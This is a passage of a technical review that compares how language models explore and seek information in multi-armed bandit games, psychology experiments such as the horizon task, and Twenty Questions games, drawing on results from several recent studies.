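| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, bandit | 0.15 | 0.13 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.15 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, farm | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, clothing | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.22 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.07 / 0.56 |

UCB scored 0.15 in every scenario, which is the score for trying each arm once and then staying with the best, since the two worse arms lose 25 and 50 out of a possible 500. Greedy choice would score the same, because without noise one trial reveals an arm's exact value. A score of 0.15 therefore shows that a model tried all the arms, but not that it would try an arm again after bad luck.

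With meaningless labels, Qwen and Gemini matched UCB's score or came very close. OLMo did much worse, and in the farm and clothing scenarios it tried fewer than 1.5 of the three arms on average.

Misleading labels raised regret sharply for Qwen and OLMo. With helpful rank labels in the bandit scenario, Qwen's regret was 0.00, lower than UCB's, because it chose the arm called "Highest Reward" every time. When the labels were swapped, the same habit led to a regret of 0.79. In the clothing scenario with misleading rank labels, OLMo chose the worst arm in all 100 rounds of its ten games.

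High regret with misleading rank labels may reflect misplaced trust in the labels as much as an inability to explore. A player who trusts the label "Highest Reward" has no reason to try other arms, and while it stays with that arm, it sees nothing that contradicts the label. Austin and colleagues count any influence of the labels as a departure from correct play, but trusting the labels is unreasonable only if the player knows they carry no information, and that wasn't in the main prompt.

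Trust is a weaker excuse for Gemini's choices in one game of the clothing scenario. The user lived in a cold climate, and the options were a flannel shirt, a midweight T-shirt and a tank top. Gemini had already seen the flannel shirt earn 25 and the T-shirt 50, so the ranking suggested by the weather was wrong. The untried tank top would have earned 75. Gemini rejected it in its written reasoning as "objectively the worst choice" for the cold, and a round later went back to the flannel shirt.

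Gemini's good scores also depended on the small number of arms. With five arms and misleading rank labels, its regret in the bandit scenario rose from 0.27 to 0.60, and the model tried fewer than three of the five arms on average.

### Rewards below zero

Austin and colleagues repeated the games after subtracting 100 from every reward, so the arms averaged −25, −50 and −75 and the differences between them stayed the same. The models explored much more. In the farm scenario with meaningless labels, OLMo's regret fell from 0.47 to 0.14. In the bandit scenario with misleading rank labels, Qwen tried all three arms in every game, up from an average of 1.7 arms when rewards were positive.

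A second experiment measured how often a model switched to another arm right after its first choice. The researchers fixed that first choice as the arm with the most promising label and set its reward to a value between −2 and 2, in steps of 0.1. Qwen and OLMo switched much more often when the reward was below zero. Gemini did so only in the clothing scenario with real item names. The size of the reward had no consistent effect.

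This sensitivity to the sign counts against the idea that uncertainty drives the exploration. After one trial, the player has as much information about an arm that returned −1 as about one that returned 1, and equally little about the other two arms. A player that explored because of uncertainty should therefore switch about equally often in both cases. UCB behaves this way once it has tried every arm, because subtracting 100 from every average doesn't change which arm has the highest score.

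A player that doesn't seek information could produce the same pattern if it expects a reward of about zero from an untried arm and always picks the arm with the highest expected reward. It would stay after a reward of 1 and leave after a reward of −1. Austin and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which the models judge rewards against a scale learned from their training text. Uncertainty could also influence the choice alongside the reward's sign, since the single-decision experiment didn't vary uncertainty.

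### Telling a model to explore

*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of stating the goal. The implicit prompt told the model to maximize its reward "by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success". The explicit prompt replaced that phrase with "by finding out which arm has the highest probability of success". The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 on machines with three and five arms, drawing each arm's payout probability at random between 0 and 1.

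With the implicit prompt, the models often settled on a worse arm early. The explicit prompt clearly improved exploration, and GPT-4 had the lowest regret of the four models. On two-armed machines, GPT-4 did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling when the payout probabilities were at least 0.4 apart, but it did poorly when they were 0.2 apart.

In the 2024 study, a hint about exploration did not by itself help GPT-4. The arms' reward probabilities may explain some of the difference. When five probabilities are random, the highest averages 0.83, so the best arm is less likely to fail on its first trial than an arm with a 0.6 probability of reward. The explicit prompt also goes further than a hint and makes finding the best arm part of the task, so a model that explores more after reading it may just be following instructions.

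Austin and colleagues tried more direct instructions, first adding a warning that the labels might be misleading, then also adding the sentence "Make sure to explore". When the rank labels were misleading in the bandit scenario, Qwen's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.47 with the warning and to about 0.25 with both additions. In the clothing scenario, OLMo's regret fell from 1.00 to 0.87 with the warning and to 0.25 with both.

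The order to explore hurt performance where exploration was unnecessary. In the farm scenario with meaningless labels, Gemini already played perfectly, trying each arm once and then staying with the best. Adding the warning and the order raised its regret from 0.15 to about 0.18, although there was no noise and nothing left to learn after three rounds.

A model may also know that it should explore but be unable to calculate when. Choi and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and partners that were right 60% and 40% of the time. With the ordinary prompt, the model was mostly choosing the worse partner by the end of 50% of games. This fell to 23% when the prompt included the UCB formula, and to zero when a program calculated the UCB scores and the model only had to choose a partner. The model could use the scores but couldn't reliably calculate them. In the last test, however, the program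 was deciding how much an uncertain option was worth.

### Search tasks without luck

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, tested exploration in three search tasks that are not bandits. The same query always gets the same answer, and only the best result found counts, so a bad query only uses up a turn. Each task contains traps, which look good early on but don't lead to better results.

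In the first task, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. In the second, it explores a tree in which some branches start well and then stall, while others start badly and keep improving. In the third, it sets a list of true/false switches to satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible. The models had 36 or 48 queries, and up to 60 in the tree task.

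The researchers compared the models with programs a few lines long. In the hidden curve task, the program spread 80% of its queries across the whole range and used the rest near the best point so far. With 36 queries, it reached 94% of the maximum on average, compared with 85% for GPT-5. In the tree task, the program reached 94% with 36 queries, compared with 58% for GPT-5, and 97% with 60 queries, compared with 77%. The gap was smaller in the switches task, where the program reached 84% with 48 queries and GPT-5 reached 78%.

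The people who wrote these programs had also designed the traps, which gave them an advantage over the models. But the models' own results suggest poor exploration. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent attempts and keeping the best result improved their scores, even though JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that this can't help an optimal player on these tasks. Regular summaries of the history also improved their scores.

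### Which differences matter

These tests differ in many ways, so the most reliable comparisons are within a single study, where the researchers changed one thing and kept the model the same.

Labels and instructions had the largest effects of this kind. Swapping two labels took Qwen from perfect play to a regret of 0.79, and adding a warning and an instruction to explore removed most of that regret. Summarizing the reward history also helped, consistent with the 2024 finding. With meaningless labels in the farm scenario, Qwen's regret was 0.15 when it saw averages and 0.38 when it saw the raw list of rewards.

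Differences in noise probably explain much of the contrast between Gemini's near-perfect scores and GPT-5's early commitments. Austin and colleagues found similar patterns when they added noise, but the noise was mild. Even at its highest level, one draw from the best arm beat one draw from the middle arm about 92% of the time, so trying each arm once was usually enough to find the best one. In the delegation task, asking each partner one question puts the better one ahead only 30% of the time and the worse one ahead 20% of the time, with a tie the other 50%, so it is nearly useless for choosing between them.

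The search tasks show that low noise doesn't guarantee success when there are too many options to try them all. Gemini's weaker play with five arms suggests the same, although that comparison used only rank labels and a few games.

The effect of reasoning is harder to isolate. In the label study, Gemini could reason at any length, while Qwen and OLMo were limited to 150 tokens (roughly a hundred words), so Gemini's advantage may come from the extra reasoning or from the model itself. With 36 queries on the hidden curve, GPT-5-mini reached 85% of the maximum with its reasoning mode off and 61% with it on. A fair test of whether newer models have overcome the 2024 failures would use the original noisy five-armed machine, with neutral labels and no hint, and vary only the amount of reasoning.

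## Psychology experiments that separate seeking information from seeking reward

Every pull in a bandit brings both a reward and some information about the arm, so total reward can't show which of the two drove a model's choices. Single choices are hard to interpret too, because the arms with low average rewards are usually also the ones the player has tried least.

Psychologists faced this problem when they studied people, so they designed games that avoid it. Language models can play text versions of these games.

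### The horizon task, step by step

The standard game of this kind is the horizon task, which Wilson and colleagues published in 2014. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave a text version to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The player faces two slot machines, each of which pays amounts that vary around a fixed average. A game has four steps:

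1. The experimenter makes the first four choices. In *unequal* games, the player sees three results from one machine and one from the other. In *equal* games, it sees two from each.
2. The player learns how many free choices it has, either one or six. This number is the *horizon*.
3. The player makes its free choices and sees what each one pays.
4. The experimenter analyses the first free choice. After that, the player's own decisions again affect how much it knows about each machine.

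In the text version, the prompt lists the four fixed results. In one unequal game, machine F has paid 51 dollars, machine J has paid 39, 40 and 26, and six rounds remain. A choice of F is very weak evidence of whether the player is seeking reward or information, because F has the higher average (51 compared with 35) and is also the machine the player knows less about.

Suppose F had paid 31 instead. A player that cares only about the next payout would probably choose J, while a player that wants to learn might choose F. But a player could also choose F for another reason, such as a habit of picking whichever machine is listed first.

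Comparing long and short games helps to rule this out. If only one choice remains, the player can't use anything it learns from F. If six remain and F gives a good result, the player can choose it five more times. A habit of picking the first machine should be equally strong in both games, but a player that explores for later gain should choose F more often in the long one. That difference is the sign of *directed exploration*, which means preferring an option because the player knows less about it.

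Equal games measure *random exploration*, in which noise in the player's choices leads it to try other options. The player has seen two results from each machine, so if it picks the one with the lower average, the reason can't be that it knows less about that machine. If it picks the lower-average machine more often in long games than in short ones, its choices are noisier when it has more time to use what it learns.

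Real games differ in their payouts, so the researchers combine many of them in a regression. For unequal games, it is

log-odds of choosing the less-known machine = b₀ + b₁ × D + b₂ × L + b₃ × D × L,

where D is the difference in average payout and L marks a long game. Directed exploration appears as a positive b₂. For equal games, the same formula predicts the choice between the two machines, and b₃ shows whether the averages matter less in long games, as they should if the player adds noise in order to explore.

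The formula also helps separate two of the possible explanations for information seeking. If gaining information is an instrumental goal, b₂ should be positive. If it is a goal in itself, the player should favour the less-known machine even with only one choice left, which would raise b₀. A raised b₀ would be weaker evidence, though, because other habits can also raise it.

### High reward without exploration

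GPT-3 earned more than people but showed no directed exploration. Its average regret over the whole experiment was 2.72, compared with 3.24 for people. In long games, people started with higher regret but improved more, and finished about level with GPT-3.

In unequal games, the horizon had no detectable effect on GPT-3's choice of the less-known machine. The estimate of b₂ was −0.15 (standard error 0.27), so the data don't rule out a modest effect. GPT-3 also had a strong bias towards the machine with more results in the prompt, which is evidence against it seeking information for its own sake. Binz and Schulz suggest that the bias came partly from its training to predict the next word, since a phrase that has just appeared several times is likely to appear again.

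In equal games, GPT-3's choices depended on the difference in averages, as people's do. But its choices were not noticeably noisier in long games, so there was no sign that it used noise strategically. The researchers call its play a rudimentary form of random exploration. This label needs care because they ran GPT-3 at temperature 0, where the same prompt always leads to the same answer. The apparent randomness is the variation in choices that the averages don't predict, which could include responses to particular numbers or to the order of the list.

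Later models showed much the same combination of high reward and little exploration. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) tested 35 language models on seven psychology experiments, including the horizon task. Of the seven models they examined most closely, which included GPT-4, Claude 1 and Llama 2, all but Google's text-bison earned more than the average person on the horizon task. These models explored less than people, except for the chat version of Llama 2, whose choices showed more random exploration than people's. The ordinary version of Llama 2 earned a similar reward without it, so the extra training that turned the model into a chatbot probably caused the difference.

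These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and, in both studies, had to name a machine without writing any reasoning first. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested two prompts that asked for reasoning, but not on the horizon task.

### How the prompt changes the result

Loya, Sinha and Futrell (2023), in *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities*, repeated the horizon task with three OpenAI models, including a version of GPT-3, and varied the prompt and the temperature. Both affected regret, but the prompt had a larger effect.

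Asking for chain of thought lowered regret, but adding only the words "Thinking step by step I choose Machine" raised it, because the model still had to name a machine before it could reason. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 came closest to human results. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to compare the average payouts and explained how to calculate them, it did better than people.

Another prompt told GPT-3.5 to choose the machine it had seen less often. It then did worse than random choice. This is odd, because the less-seen machine is the better one half the time, so following the instruction exactly should work about as well as choosing at random.

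Loya and colleagues conclude that simple changes to the prompt produce a human-like balance of exploration and exploitation, because regret fell over the six free choices, as it does for people. But regret also falls for a player that chooses carelessly at first and then learns from the results. The researchers did not separate first choices by how much the model knew about each machine, so they didn't measure directed exploration. The study shows that GPT-3's result with one prompt shouldn't be taken as representative of language models in general.

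### Estimating the weight of uncertainty

The horizon task uses only one choice per game. In another approach, the player chooses freely for the whole game, and researchers then estimate how much uncertainty affected its choices. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to two bandit games for which earlier studies had collected human data.

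They assumed that a player keeps an estimate of each arm's average reward and of how uncertain that estimate is. Both follow from the rewards the player has seen. Each arm then gets a score:

score = estimated average + φ × uncertainty + ρ (only for the arm chosen last).

The probability of choosing an arm is proportional to exp(β × score). With a high β, the player nearly always picks the highest-scoring arm, while a low β means more random exploration. The weight φ measures directed exploration and works much like the bonus in UCB. The last weight, ρ, measures the tendency to repeat a choice.

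To check their method, the researchers simulated players with weights close to those of people in the harder game, about 0.17 for β, 0.87 for φ and 5.4 for ρ. Suppose such a player chooses between one arm with an estimated average of 60 and an uncertainty of 2, and another with an average of 58 and an uncertainty of 8. Without a repetition bonus, the scores are 61.7 and 65.0, so the player picks the less certain arm about 63% of the time. If φ were 0, this would drop to 42%. Similarly, if φ stayed at 0.87 but the player had just chosen the first arm, the bonus for repeating it would lower the figure to about 41%.

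The easier game had two arms with fixed average rewards and lasted ten rounds. The arms differed by about 11 points on average, while a single reward typically differed from its arm's average by about 3 points. Trying each arm once would correctly identify the better one about 90% of the time.

The harder game had four arms and lasted 300 rounds. Each arm's average reward drifted, so the player became less certain about any arm they ignored, and a bad arm could become the best. The human data came from 45 people in the easier game and 31 in the harder one.

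The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 with and without a request to think out loud. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at low and high reasoning effort, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off and on, and DeepSeek-R1, which has no setting to adjust its reasoning.

### Reasoning helps more when the arms stay the same

In the two-armed game, reward-based results hardly differed. People chose the leading arm in 89% of rounds and the models in 84% to 96%. Total regret differed by roughly one wrong choice per game.

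The weights differed much more. Without reasoning, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 chose more randomly than people and gave less weight (φ) to uncertainty. Writing out their reasoning raised φ and reduced randomness in all three. Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to the human value, GPT-4o-mini stayed below it and DeepSeek-V3 rose above it. More reasoning also raised φ in o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and o3-mini exceeded the human value at high reasoning effort.

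For each model, the researchers changed only the reasoning, so this is good evidence that reasoning affects how a model explores. Changing the temperature had no systematic effect, so random word choice doesn't explain the results.

The pattern was different when the arms drifted. Thinking out loud raised φ in Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but φ stayed below zero, which means these models tended to avoid uncertain arms. GPT-4o-mini benefited little from thinking out loud. In o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, more reasoning raised φ and reduced randomness, but Zhang and colleagues found almost no directed exploration.

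People had the lowest regret in this game. The models relied most heavily on the leading arm around round 50 and adjusted only later. UCB did the same, and in its usual form it assumes that the arms don't change. Reasoning still greatly reduced regret. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did better than the standard algorithms and came closer to people. If the estimates of φ are right, their gains must have come mostly from better use of the rewards they saw.

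The weights summarize a player's choices, not how it arrives at them. Zhang and colleagues fitted the same formula to UCB and found a large φ, as expected, but also a tendency to repeat choices. UCB has no rule for repeating choices and picks the same arm again because that arm still has the highest score. We should be just as careful about inferring habits or motives from the weights fitted to a language model's choices.

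A second analysis shows that the results depend heavily on the formula. It adds noise to each arm's average and divides that noise by (number of trials + 1)^α, so with a positive α the noise shrinks as the player tries the arm more often. An α of 0.5 gives the lowest long-run regret. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, α was about 0, so their noise stayed roughly constant. For o3-mini it was above 0.5, which the researchers interpret as too little exploration.

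This seems to contradict o3-mini's high φ in the two-armed game, but both results could come from a player that tries the unknown arm right away and then stays with the leading arm. Such a player gives uncertainty a lot of weight at the start and hardly explores after that.

### Taking reward out of the search

A third approach gives no reward while the player gathers evidence. Guiomar and colleagues used it in their four-button game, where one button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Only the final guess earns or loses points, and a player with no evidence would guess correctly 25% of the time.

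The best possible player is right in 67.8% of games, averaged over all lengths. The 46 people who completed the experiment each played 100 games in a live competition. They were right about 61% of the time, as were the best models. To find out where players lost accuracy, the researchers calculated the best guess from the evidence each player had gathered. The *sampling loss* is the difference in accuracy between the best possible player and these calculated guesses, which is the accuracy lost through badly chosen presses. The *inference loss* is the difference in accuracy between the calculated guesses and the player's actual ones, which is the accuracy lost through misreading the evidence.

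The table shows averages for people and for the eight models that played at both low and high reasoning effort. Losses are in percentage points, and the last column is 68% minus both losses.

| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| Eight models, low effort | 8.0 | 13.9 | 46% |
| Eight models, high effort | 5.1 | 2.9 | 60% |

With high effort, the models were right about as often as people. They read the results of their presses well but lost more points by choosing poor presses, whereas people chose almost perfectly and lost more points by misreading the results.

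Extended reasoning cut the inference loss by 10.9 points, or nearly four fifths, and the sampling loss by 3.0 points, or less than two fifths. The difference therefore isn't only because the inference loss was larger to begin with. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain it either. At the high setting, OpenAI's freely downloadable model gpt-oss-20b used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning in the pressing rounds, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for the final guess.

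Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort came closest to people's sampling loss, with 2.8 points. Some of the models' disadvantage may come from rounds with hidden buttons. People's screens did not let them press a hidden button, but a model could name one and waste the round. The main contrast remained after excluding games with invalid presses. In the remaining games, reasoning reduced the inference loss by 10.4 points and the sampling loss by 3.9.

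In this game, a model can also have serious problems choosing its presses and still lose only a few points. At low effort, GPT-5's presses hardly depended on what it had seen, and it lost only 7.3 points as a result.

### Why pressing the likeliest button is best

A very short game is enough to see why the best rule here is to press the likeliest button and not the least-tested one.

Suppose a player has two presses before guessing which button is biased. It presses A first and sees red, which raises the chance that A is the biased button from 25% to 37.5% and lowers the chance for each of the others to about 21%. If the player presses A again, its guess will be right 44% of the time. If it presses the untested button B instead, its guess will be right 37.5% of the time, the same as without a second press. Even if B shows red, B only becomes as likely as A to be the biased button, so the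 player can do no better than guess A.

The second press of A also gives more information about which button is biased, 0.13 bits on average compared with 0.09 for B. The player knows less about how often B shows red, but its task is to find the biased button. Pressing the less-tested option is therefore a mistake here, though it would count as directed exploration in the horizon task. If A had shown green, its chance of being the biased button would have dropped to about 6%, and the three untested buttons would have been the most likely. Under the same rule, the player would then press one of those.

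A sampling loss can therefore come from pressing buttons at random, staying too long with one button or visiting too many. Some of the results for GPT-5 at high effort fit visiting too many. By the end of the longest games, the buttons it named in its final guesses had an average 80% chance of being the biased one, compared with 61% for the buttons it pressed. Hidden buttons probably explain part of this difference, but models at high effort pressed the most likely button less often than people did, even though they were good at naming it at the end.

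People may succeed partly out of habit. A person who tends to repeat a choice after seeing red will often follow the best rule without calculating anything. Hiding buttons helps to test this, because a player whose favourite button is hidden can't repeat the press and has to pick the next best. People's advantage over the models was especially clear in those rounds, so habit alone is unlikely to explain it.

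Centaur, a Llama model with extra training on people's choices in psychology experiments, did barely better than chance and no better than comparable Llama models. It had to answer without written reasoning, which may have hurt its performance. But training on human choices was evidently not enough to make it sample the way people do in this game.

### What gpt-oss-20b's activations show

Guiomar and colleagues also recorded gpt-oss-20b's *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, during 50 games at each reasoning level. In each round, they averaged the activations over the last five tokens of the model's reasoning. They trained a *probe*, a linear formula, to predict the model's choice from these averages.

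At both reasoning levels, a probe trained at that level accounted for more than 80% of the variation in choices it had not been trained on. A probe trained at one level did not predict choices at the other, so the model's choices seem to correspond to different patterns of activation when it reasons more.

The researchers then followed one game in which the evidence favoured button C at first and button A from about round 11. At high effort, the activations started near those typical of choosing C, moved away in round 12 and settled near those typical of choosing A from round 14. At low effort, they stayed near those for C to the end. A statistical model fitted to the choices had predicted this, because it estimated that gpt-oss-20b gives too much weight to early evidence at low effort.

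This is weak evidence about information seeking. The probe predicts which button the model chooses, not how uncertain the model is or whether it expects to learn anything from the press. The model may already have written down its choice by the last five tokens of its reasoning, so the probe's success is unsurprising. The researchers showed the change over time in only one example game, and they note that their results are correlational. Showing that these activations cause the choice would require altering them and checking whether the model presses a different button.

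### Hypotheses that take several trials to test

In the four-button game, a single red or green result is weak evidence. Models gather evidence better when each test gives a clear answer. Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, tested this in a simple text game called Feature World. The game contains objects of different colours and shapes, and a hidden rule determines which ones give a reward. The player has to find a rewarding object within the maximum number of steps the best strategy would need. A revision of the paper in October 2025 added newer models.

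When a single feature such as "blue" determined the reward, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 played almost perfectly, and GPT-4o did better than random choice. When the reward required two features together, such as "blue" and "cube", Gemini 2.5 Pro remained close to the best possible score, but most of the others did much worse, and GPT-4o was no better than random choice with more than seven colours.

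Good play in the single-feature game does not show that a model values information. If a red cube gives no reward, both "red" and "cube" are ruled out, so the next object should be neither red nor a cube. That object tests two new features, but it also has the best chance of giving a reward right away, so a player that cares only about reward would choose it too.

The researchers also used a text version of Alchemy, a game with hidden causal rules that a player can work out only by combining what it learns over several trials. Some models did better than a simple strategy with no memory, but they had trouble improving from one trial to the next. They did improve when prompted to summarize their observations at regular intervals. The summaries also helped some models when the rules changed without warning. Gemini 2.5 did best overall, followed by Claude 3.7, while GPT-4o and o4-mini had the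 most trouble.

Sawyer and colleagues conclude that such models struggle mainly with building up knowledge over time, rather than with choosing an informative action in the moment. In the four-button game, however, models at high effort combined the evidence well and chose their presses less well. The difference in noise between the two tasks may explain part of this. In Feature World, one failed object rules out a feature for good, so the next test is fairly easy to choose. In the button game, the player has to weigh a series of unreliable results before every press.

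## Twenty Questions and how informative the models' questions are

In Twenty Questions, the player has to make up questions rather than choose among four buttons as in the button game. The answers are mostly reliable, whereas every button press gives an unreliable result. How good a question is depends on which candidates the earlier answers have left.

Psychologists have studied Twenty Questions since at least the 1960s. In 2023, Bertolazzi and colleagues used it to score ChatGPT's questions by their expected information gain. They tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo and did not examine the effect of written reasoning, as Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira point out in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026). Zhang, Lu and Jaitly used twenty-question games to examine how well models plan over several turns.

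### How researchers score a question

To measure how informative a model's questions are, researchers need a questioner, an answerer, a list of candidates and a way to score each question. The model under test asks the questions, and another language model usually answers them, because the questions can't be known in advance. The questioner sees the list of candidates in a closed game, but in an open game it knows only the kind of thing it has to identify, such as an object or a city. Researchers need a list even in an open game, because they can't calculate how much a question narrowed the possibilities without first defining them.

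The *realised* gain of a question is the drop in entropy after the actual answer, so unlike expected gain, it depends partly on luck. A player who guesses the right one of 64 candidates on the first turn realises 6 bits, although the question's expected gain is only 0.12 bits. The luck evens out over many games if every candidate is the target equally often.

Even expected gains are hard to compare between early and late turns, because a question's expected gain cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains. If the answers so far leave two candidates with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, only 0.47 bits remain, and a question that distinguishes the two gains all 0.47 in expectation. That is less than the 0.54 bits expected from an opening question that splits 64 equally likely candidates into 8 and 56. Dividing the expected gain by the remaining entropy corrects for this. The late question then scores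 0.47/0.47 = 1, and the opening question scores 0.54/6 = 0.09.

A question that halves a set of equally likely candidates always gains 1 bit, but its *normalised* gain is 1/6 when 64 candidates are left and 1 when two are left. A model can therefore raise its average normalised gain just by getting further into the game.

### Six models in an open game

In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in an open game. The prompt told the model to identify a hidden thing within 20 turns, using one yes/no question or one guess per turn. It did not recommend halving the possibilities or any other strategy. There were two sets of targets, one of 111 common animals, places, foods and objects, and one of 200 objects. The answerer was either GPT-5-mini or a version of Qwen3-30B. It could also reply "partially" or "not applicable", which the researchers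 counted as a "pass".

The researchers scored the questions after each game, using a list of candidates that the questioner never saw. For the common targets, this list had 405 entries, all equally likely at the start. A language model answered each question as if each candidate were the target. The researchers then multiplied a candidate's probability by 0.98 if the candidate fitted the actual answer, by 0.02 if it conflicted with that answer, and by 0.5 if the question had no clear answer for that candidate. They then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1.

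Suppose two candidates are equally likely, the question is true of the first, and the answer is "yes". The first candidate's probability rises to 98% if the question is false of the second, but only to 66% if it is partly true of the second.

To check the scores, the researchers showed a person 200 pairs of questions, each with the game so far and the list of candidates. They asked which question in each pair would narrow the possibilities more, and the person picked the one with the higher normalised gain in 153 cases.

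The table shows the results with GPT-5-mini as the answerer.

| Questioner | Common targets found | Normalised gain | Objects found | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 17% | 0.156 | 11% | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 0.156 | 14% | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28% | 0.167 | 27% | 0.161 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 0.177 | 33% | 0.205 |
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 0.203 | 38% | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 0.205 | 42% | 0.222 |

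GPT-5 did best, but it missed almost half of the common targets and used 17 turns on average. A player who knew the 405 candidates could always have identified the target with nine yes/no questions that each split the remaining candidates in half. GPT-5 didn't know the candidates, but 20 such questions can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the turn limit alone doesn't explain its failures.

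Wrong answers from GPT-5-mini don't explain the questioner's failures either. The researchers had two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answer the questions from 111 games again. The questioner had failed in 72% of these games. When both models gave the same clear "yes" or "no", GPT-5-mini's original answer matched theirs 99.9% of the time.

The gains for the object set are less reliable than those for the common set. The paper lists 200 hidden objects but only 188 candidates for scoring, so some hidden objects appear to be missing from the candidate list.

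### Good questions and wrong guesses

Models that asked more informative questions generally found more targets, though not consistently. When Qwen3-30B answered the questions about common targets, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-4B both had an average normalised gain of about 0.17, but Gemini found 46% of the targets and Qwen3-4B found 21%. GPT-5-mini had the highest gain in these games, 0.225, but found 40%.

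A model can ask a good question and then fail to use the answer. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving several models the same completed set of questions and answers and asking each to name the target. Stronger models succeeded more often, so at least some of the failures came from the final guess. GPT-5-mini answered almost every question correctly, but the questioner still has to combine up to 19 answers and think of something that fits them all.

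The models also made most of their progress early. On average, games about common targets ended with the equivalent of two to six equally likely candidates left out of 405. The range is wide partly because the paper doesn't state the unit for its entropy values. The remaining uncertainty often stopped falling in the later turns, and it stopped sooner for weaker models.

Broad category questions probably account for most of the early progress. Questions such as whether the target is alive or whether people make it are easy to think of, and they rule out large groups of candidates whatever the target is. They don't help once only similar animals are left. The player then needs to ask about a feature that only some of those animals have, and has to know which ones have it.

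Huang and colleagues also found that, as the game went on, most models asked more questions that had no clear "yes" or "no" answer for the remaining candidates. Several of the stronger models asked many such questions and still did well. An answer of "partially" is also evidence, because it makes candidates with a clear "yes" or "no" less likely.

### Do reasoning models ask better questions?

Pedrozo and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning in a game called Guess My City. The target was one of the world's 40 most populous cities, so each game started with 5.32 bits of uncertainty. One language model asked questions, a second answered them, and a third removed the cities that the answer had ruled out. The score was realised gain. Each model played three games for every city, with up to 30 turns per game.

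In the closed version, the questioner saw the remaining cities before every question, arranged by region, country and state. In the open version, it saw only the earlier questions and answers. In both versions, the prompt included an instruction to "eliminate roughly half the remaining possibilities".

| Questioner | Reasoning | Closed: cities found | Turns | Bits per turn | Open: cities found | Turns | Bits per turn |
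|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 77% | 16.0 | 0.42 | 8% | 29.6 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 100% | 8.9 | 0.65 | 94% | 15.8 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | No | 100% | 8.0 | 0.70 | 10% | 29.1 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | Yes | 100% | 7.1 | 0.78 | 93% | 14.9 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 100% | 9.3 | 0.64 | 81% | 18.7 | 0.35 |

Qwen3-8B offers the cleanest comparison because the same model can be run with its reasoning mode on or off. In the closed game, reasoning raised its information gain per turn by about half and nearly halved the number of turns. The larger Qwen model came close to the best possible play, which is to halve the list with every question and takes about six turns, including the final guess.

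The difference is much larger in the open game, where Qwen3-8B went from 8% without reasoning to 94% with it, but most of that difference can't be due to better questions. Without reasoning, its questions removed an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits of uncertainty, which leaves the equivalent of 1.3 cities. The model had almost always narrowed the list to one or two cities by the end, but it rarely named the right one. Its gain per turn is low largely because it kept asking questions until it ran out of turns.

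There are at least two possible reasons. The model wasn't given the list of candidate cities, so it may have considered many smaller cities that weren't on it. The prompt also told it to avoid questions that "reveal the specific target", although the game ended only when it named the city. Reasoning may have helped the model work out that it had to guess. Llama-3.1-8B found 81% of the cities without reasoning, so reasoning isn't necessary for success in this game.

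Pedrozo and colleagues also looked at which questions the reasoning models considered before choosing one. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract these questions from the written reasoning and calculated the gain each would have brought. In the open game, Qwen3-30B considered 7.6 questions per turn and chose the one with the highest gain 25% of the time. Qwen3-8B considered 9.7 and chose the best one 19% of the time. Both models chose the best question about twice as often as they would have by picking at random from the questions they considered.

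These rates make the models' choices look worse than they were, because the researchers used realised gain to decide which question was best. In the closed game, the best questions Qwen3-30B considered had an average gain of 1.40 bits. No yes/no question has an expected gain above 1 bit, so many of these "best" questions must have been lucky. If the model considered naming Tokyo and the target happened to be Tokyo, that counted as the best question, even though a sensible player with 40 cities left would not have asked it. Expected gain would have been a fairer standard, since luck doesn't average out when researchers select the question with the highest realised gain.

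The gains were highest in the early turns and fell as the list got shorter, as in Huang and colleagues' open game. Having less left to learn doesn't fully explain the fall, because a player that halves a list of equally likely cities gains close to 1 bit every turn until one city is left.

### Judging a questioner by its longest games

Expected gain measures how good a question is on average. *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) argues that the worst case matters more when mistakes have serious consequences. For example, a doctor's questions might identify most diseases quickly but take far too long to identify one that is dangerous.

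The best question can differ between the two standards. Suppose there are four candidates, where A has a probability of 0.7 and B, C and D have 0.1 each. The game ends when the player knows the answer.

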